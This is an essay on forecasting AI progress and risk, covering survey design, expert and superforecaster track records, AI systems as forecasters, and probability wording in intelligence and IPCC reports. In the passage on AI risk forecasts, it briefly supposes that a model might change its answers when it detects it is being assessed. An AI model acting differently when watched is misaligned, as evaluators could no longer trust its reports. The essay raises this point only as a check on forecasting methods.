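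Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it did for this question. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20%. The same belief can lead to an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the scoring rule and on whether the expert noticed that the question was about the panel's vote share.

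At least one superforecaster said they had misread the question. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP members to choose the rapid scenario. That sentence is now accurate, but the correction can't show how many people answered the question they expected instead of the one they were asked.

The institute worded the question indirectly because a forecast of a vote can be scored objectively, while a forecast of "rapid progress" can't, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. One coauthor of the report also argued that the mistake didn't greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepts both points and suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking about the vote. Researchers would get both the belief that readers want to know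 and a forecast they can score.

The scenarios also caused confusion. The slow scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no option for slower progress. One critic thought AI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that scenario's abilities by 2030, while some people told the institute that AI had already reached them.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

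In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. Participants estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave an overall economic forecast as well as one for each scenario. Their answers can show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how its abilities will affect the economy.

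For a simple example, suppose everyone expects growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. The overall forecast is then

2% + p × (g − 2%),

where p is the probability of rapid progress and g is the growth rate it would bring. An economist who says p is 20% and g is 3% expects 2.2% growth. Doubling p to 40% raises this only to 2.4%, but changing g to 8% raises it to 3.2%. Two people can therefore agree completely about AI progress and still have very different economic forecasts.

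Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of capable AI, not about how fast AI will improve. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts for the medium run. Even with rapid progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5%, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

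If this finding is right, better benchmark scores will do little to settle arguments about growth and jobs. Evidence about how quickly companies adopt AI, and what happens to their output and staff when they do, would be more useful. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario than their closely grouped overall forecasts suggest.

### Why one study says 20% and another 1%

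In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues published much more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They had surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24, assuming companies and governments took no new measures. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% when experts assumed that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

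LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the word "catastrophe":

| | Delphi study | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | over 1 million | over 10% of humanity (more than 800 million) | 50 |
| Other ways to qualify | over $100 billion in losses, or harm to rights or democracy on a civilisational scale | none | $100 billion in damage |
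| Number reported | mean | median | median |

Losses of $100 billion are small for the world, since they equal roughly 0.3% of what the American economy alone produces in a year. AI could cause losses that large through unemployment or environmental damage without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for catastrophe is more lenient than those in forecasting tournaments, and that its parts may not be equally severe. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the 10% figure in its first listed finding but doesn't define "catastrophic" until further down the page.

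LEAP's question about major harm is more comparable to the Delphi study. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it will have happened by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi study's figures than LEAP's catastrophe forecasts are. But it is still lower than the Delphi study's 21.5%, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count as major harm. The Delphi study's broader definition of harm and its use of means may explain some of the remaining difference.

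The 24 risks also shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, so an AI-designed weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one event could cause several kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall chance, and their figures imply only that it is at least 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone.

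### Small probabilities and willing participants

The answer format can matter even more than the definition. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. People without a clear number in mind may write 5% to mean "unlikely". The format probably affects experienced forecasters less, but their estimates below 1% still deserve less trust than their decimal places suggest.

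The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 20% of those invitees completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and everyone rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise. They acknowledge that such participants may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

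Suppose half of all AI experts are worried and would put a risk at 20%, while the other half would put it at 2%. The average across all experts would be 11%. If 30% of the worried experts answer the survey and only 10% of the others do, the response rate is 20%, but three-quarters of the answers come from worried experts and the survey's average is 15.5%. The 95% interval that Saeri and colleagues give for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't account for this bias. Recruiting more experts in the same way would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

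## How accurate human and AI forecasters have been

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022, long enough ago to check some of its short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions whose outcomes are known, on subjects from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons. Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

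| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but all four results probably came from language models improving faster than expected. If the results were independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. If one cause produced all four, the set would be only as likely as its least likely result, and the ratio would be 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or just under four.

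Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly because they tend to expect progress in their own fields. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

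### Individuals, medians and trend lines

Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's good score can't have come from the questions about AI benchmarks.

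The median of all forecasts in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of them, but it showed no clear advantage over extending the trend. Combining forecasts works because some individual errors cancel out. If one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The average forecast of 40% scores a better 0.36. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament underestimated AI.

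The most important result is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. The median AI expert gave a much higher estimate of the risk of extinction from AI than the median superforecaster, and policymakers want to know which to believe. They can't decide by comparing short-range records, because the accurate forecasters in this tournament were spread across both views. Neither a superforecaster's success with geopolitics nor an expert's success with benchmarks is a reason to prefer that person's estimate.

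A real relationship could still exist. With at most 169 participants, the data can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.15 from zero, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. More of the tournament's questions will have known outcomes in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

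### Later misses

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022, even over much shorter periods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts made for LEAP, the continuing expert panel. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists predicted lower scores. AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

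The panel did no better on programming. Todd's forecast for the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% a year before then. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%, but by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By April, AI had also reached the 80% time horizon that most panellists expected for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

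The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Bryna Kra's complaint that machines were producing solutions faster than mathematicians could read them.

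The researchers' median of 2054 allows for some chance of a solution by 2026. Someone who gave even odds by 2054 and thought the chance was the same every year would have put it at about 4% by September 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%. That forecast is harder to excuse than the researchers', because it came only months before the solution and after AI had made rapid progress on FrontierMath. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, and he did so in July 2025. But one correct prediction is weak evidence of skill when so many people make public predictions about AI.

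### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

A list of misses can give the impression that nobody forecasts AI well. In a survey about 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its authors' social media posts, did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
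| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before its release. Later respondents had the advantage of knowing this score, and they gave higher forecasts.

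Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the respondents' overall accuracy does not support early dates. As in the tournament, skill at forecasting the next year did not indicate which view of the next few decades was right.

*AI 2027* has one of the best-documented records of any long AI forecast. In this scenario, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they thought a long delay more plausible than a very early arrival. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, found that its quantitative measures were moving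 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to 75% of the prediction.

The overall grade combines errors in both directions. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the grade from 65% to 75%. Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace in a graph they had published with an error in it.

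Company leaders' predictions were also too early, though not by much. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that only one of five well-known predictions came true on time. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was one of the failures. The two assessments are compatible because the ledger grades a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

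Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and total employment by now. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly more than the typical forecast of 4%. Saying that forecasters "underestimated AI" overall would hide the fact that a forecaster can be far too low on test scores, slightly low on use and about right on the economy.

### Why a straight line falls short

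Todd attributes part of his error to misjudging the shape of progress. The item response formula used to place models and tasks on one scale sets the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds, but the percentage score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Suppose a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, and each generation of models adds 1.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 5.5. The last column shows the prediction of someone who draws a straight line through the first two scores:

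| Generation | Log-odds | Score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 38% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 77% | 26% |

By the fourth generation, the straight line is 51 points too low, although progress never sped up. A line drawn later is too high. Extending the rise from 38% to 77% predicts 116% for the fifth generation, which would actually score 95%.

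Actual FrontierMath scores rose much less regularly, from 2% to 24% with o3, then to about 41% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These are rises of 2.7, 0.8 and 3.1 in log-odds. Part of the last rise may come from a change in the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A forecaster using log-odds would have avoided the worst errors but would still have had to guess when the jumps would come.

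The shape of the curve can't explain the errors in the revenue forecasts, because revenue has no ceiling at 100%. Many respondents to the 2025 survey already assumed that revenue would multiply by two or three each year, but it multiplied by about 4.8.

### Correlated errors, bad luck or a change of pace

Some experts told Alexander that these misses might not show a flaw in how people forecast AI. Errors about AI are highly correlated, so many of them can come from a single mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a year of rapid progress, in which AI would beat all ten of their benchmark forecasts. The chance of ten misses is then 20%. Someone who treated the misses as independent would calculate it as one in ten million and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was very bad.

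Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the misses continue. The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, the researchers' survey from 2024, the LEAP forecasts from 2025 and the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem from 2026. Four independent events that each had a 20% chance would all happen only 0.16% of the time. But these forecasts overlap, and a single lasting acceleration could have made all of them wrong. This list was also compiled to show failures, so it leaves out successes like those in the 2025 survey.

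The evidence that AI progress has sped up is fairly strong. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and it did. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests a further acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this estimate implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which puts this part of the *AI 2027* scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, less than three months old, had given an acceleration of that size less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, a rival model that had given it a 40% chance should gain at least tenfold in credibility relative to theirs.

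Forecasters can be blamed for leaving too little room for a change of pace, though not for failing to foresee exactly when it would come. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which can be worse than picking either. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every four on the fast one, after a year it will be 3.3 hours or eight hours. A forecast of about five hours with a range from four to six would be wrong in both cases. A calibrated forecaster would give each trend a probability and state a range wide enough to include both results.

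The record also justifies raising forecasts somewhat on questions about test scores. Tripling the odds, for example, turns a 10% forecast into 25% and a 1% forecast into 3%, which is roughly the difference between the tournament's superforecasters and its experts on AI. The same correction would have made other forecasts worse, because people overestimated how much AI would help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial and correctly expected small effects on the economy. Forecasters should adjust their forecasts for each type of question according to the record for that type, but there is no record for catastrophes.

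Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters in the group expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The METR report influenced them most, although they could not see the redacted evidence behind it. They may well be right, and we will know the outcome soon enough to score their forecasts.

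### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast many short-range events about as well as the best people, but they reached this level only recently. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. A few months later, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still more accurate than every model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

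In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap between AI models and superforecasters on ForecastBench had probably closed. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices and conflict records, and half from prediction platforms. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

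An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of newer questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates to their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasts, but its objection is sound.

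Some AI forecasters may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for questions from prediction platforms, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been given. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found none that were demonstrably more accurate. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions therefore means that the best AI system and the best people each improved slightly, if at all, on a price that both could see.

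Weaker systems forecast much more accurately when they are given the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading entries, scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

Metaculus runs live contests, so its human baseline doesn't go out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so combining forecasts doesn't help if most of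 the contributors are poor.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville warns that such contests are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. A year earlier, de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville's view changed mainly because an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time for that kind of analysis.

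### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

These contests favour questions with plenty of data and an outcome within months, so success in them doesn't show that AI systems can answer the questions policymakers most need answered. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does well at weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. There is no market price or long data series for the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

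Matching superforecasters is also less reassuring on AI than on other subjects, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of only 9.7% to the AI results that occurred. The AI forecasters that did well in the summer contests were no better than people at foreseeing that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved.

Conditional forecasting is a separate skill. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional forecast is. The researchers Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

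Causal questions are even harder. A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who is deciding what to do. For example, governments impose mask mandates when a pandemic is already severe, so a forecast could correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if mandates reduce deaths. Nobody can score a causal forecast directly, because we never see what would have happened under the other decision.

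The institute is using Freeciv, a free computer strategy game in which players build up civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often an event happens, which gives its probability instead of a single yes or no. They can also change one decision in the saved game and measure its effect.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of forecast can come apart. In half of 100 games, an enemy threatens a city:

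| Situation | Games | Cities that fall |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with walls | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Threatened, without walls | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Not threatened, with walls | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| Not threatened, without walls | 40 | 2 (5%) |

Overall, 32% of walled cities in these Freeciv games fall, compared with 16% of unwalled ones. A forecaster who gave those two figures would have perfect conditional forecasts, but the figures don't measure the effect of walls. If researchers reload the games and give every city walls, 20% fall, and if they remove all the walls, 32.5% fall, so walls protect cities. A test in Freeciv can show whether an AI system knows which pair of figures a question calls for.

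An AI system could also try to answer a causal question by making a separate conditional forecast for each combination of relevant conditions, such as whether the city is under threat. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for a machine. The method fails if it leaves out a condition that matters. Good results in Freeciv would be encouraging but might not carry over to questions about AI policy, because the game has fixed rules and few players.

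Nobody can use replays to check long-range forecasts of the real world. Current AI systems are too new to have a record on ten-year questions, and testing them on old questions is unreliable because they may have learned the answers in training. They have even less of a track record in long-range forecasting than the people in the 2022 tournament.

### AI forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing such forecasts anyway in September 2026. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook asks four leading models each week for the probability of various disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research online and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The institute publishes the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the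 first results with the median answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The models' and experts' forecasts are nearly the same for 2030 but differ threefold for 2050. AI also accounts for more of the total danger in the models' forecasts, about 70% by 2050, compared with just under half in the experts'. Some of the difference may be because the models had three more months of news about rapid AI progress.

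For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the four estimates must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. One of those three came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so Opus 5's low estimate is not simply typical of Anthropic's models. The three models' close agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because companies train their models on much of the same text, and only two companies made all four models.

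The models may also be repeating human opinion. They can find the experts' 2% online, along with much higher estimates from individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, and that the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% without giving a date. A model that averages such figures adds no independent evidence.

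Companies train their models to discuss AI safety in particular ways, which could push the models' estimates of AI risk up or down without making them more accurate. A model might also change its answer if it detects that it is being assessed. A forecasting contest about share prices or elections would not reveal either problem. The institute could look for them by checking whether models that are equally accurate on other subjects give systematically different estimates of AI risk, or whether their answers change when the same question concerns another technology.

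The outlook's main advantages are speed and volume. A model can answer hundreds of related questions every week, so researchers can see how its estimates respond to news and whether they are consistent with one another. The outlook also includes conditional forecasts. If AI capabilities reach the 75th percentile of each model's expectations in six months, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. That estimate depends on skill at conditional forecasting, which AI systems did poorly a year ago.

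Some of the outlook's forecasts will be easy to check. In September, the models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 10 March 2027 was 176. The actual score will show whether the models, too, underestimate AI progress. It will be decades before anyone can tell whether the models' 6% or the experts' 2% was more accurate.

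## Words, numbers and confidence levels in official assessments

In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles on the island and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within days.

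The 30% figure comes from a book published in 1979. The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in February 1961 contains no overall percentage, and it concerned an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad. In it, the Chiefs separated initial military success, which they viewed favourably, from ultimate success, which depended on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. If they had put the chance of getting an uprising or reinforcements at 40%, and the chance of success in that case at 75%, the overall chance would have been 30%. Kennedy could then have asked the CIA why it expected an uprising.

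### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies now give such phrases fixed meanings. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts who state a probability in words to use one of seven terms or its listed synonym. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own seven terms, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

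| US intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

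Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists writing for the IPCC call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an author who writes "likely" may put the probability anywhere from 66% to 100%. Anyone who uses these words in an AI assessment has to state whose definitions they are using.

The IPCC and ODNI both express confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC has five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which reflect the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating these levels as probabilities. American analysts use low, moderate and high, and ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

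Merging likelihood and confidence could lead to a bad decision about an AI model. Suppose an evaluator writes, "We have low confidence that this model can help a novice make a pathogen." A minister might conclude that the model probably can't and allow its release. But the evaluator may have meant that nobody had tested it properly, in which case the minister should ask for tests first.

Confidence affects how far new evidence should move an estimate. Suppose two evaluators each estimate a 5% chance that a coding agent will delete an important file. One has seen 50 deletions in 1,000 independent runs, and the other has seen one in 20. Each then watches 20 more runs and sees five deletions. If they pool their old and new runs, the first evaluator's estimate rises only to 5.4% (55 out of 1,020), while the second's triples to 15% (6 out of 40).

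A prominent American report of January 2017, on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, blurred this distinction. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, but the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report included a guide to 14 probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or had weaker evidence for it.

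Intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with how to express probability and confidence. Marchio, in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that a head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. In 1976, the agency tried percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the experiment. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, describes continuing confusion and an apparent tendency to choose "moderate" confidence by default. It also shows that the probability and confidence scales are not fully independent. Thin evidence can't justify near-certainty, so it makes no sense to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement.

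The IPCC generally reserves likelihoods for findings that have at least high confidence. That rule suits a field with long temperature records, although *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that its scales are hard to tell apart. The same rule would leave most of the important questions about AI, such as the risk of AI-assisted epidemics, without a probability because the evidence is thin. An AI assessor would do better to give the probability and say that the evidence is weak.

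### How readers understand the words

Defining a term doesn't ensure that readers will follow the definition. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered, and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. A quarter of the readers took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, to mean less than 70%.

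Letting some readers consult a table of the official definitions helped only a little. Printing the range beside each term worked better, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. For "very unlikely", defined as below 10%, the median estimate fell from 33% to 17%. Some of the remaining error may come from the wording of the sentences, since one of the three that used this term contained a double negative. Even so, an official who calls an AI disaster "very unlikely" without giving a number may leave some readers thinking the chance is one in three.

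A later study had almost 11,000 usable responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the public in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers again brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings, and made them more similar across languages. It also doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university.

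Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary speech. Definitions based on how Americans use the words matched the readings of Australian and British participants about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still didn't match, so better definitions don't remove the need to print the numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention that readers may also interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, which matters for AI.

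### How much accuracy the words lose

Numerical probabilities are useful only if the people who produce them can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They sorted each forecast into a category, replaced it with the category's midpoint and recalculated the Brier score. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

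Two categories represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Three represent low, moderate and high confidence, when analysts use them as if they were probabilities. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets:

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
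| Three categories | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| The official seven-term US scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

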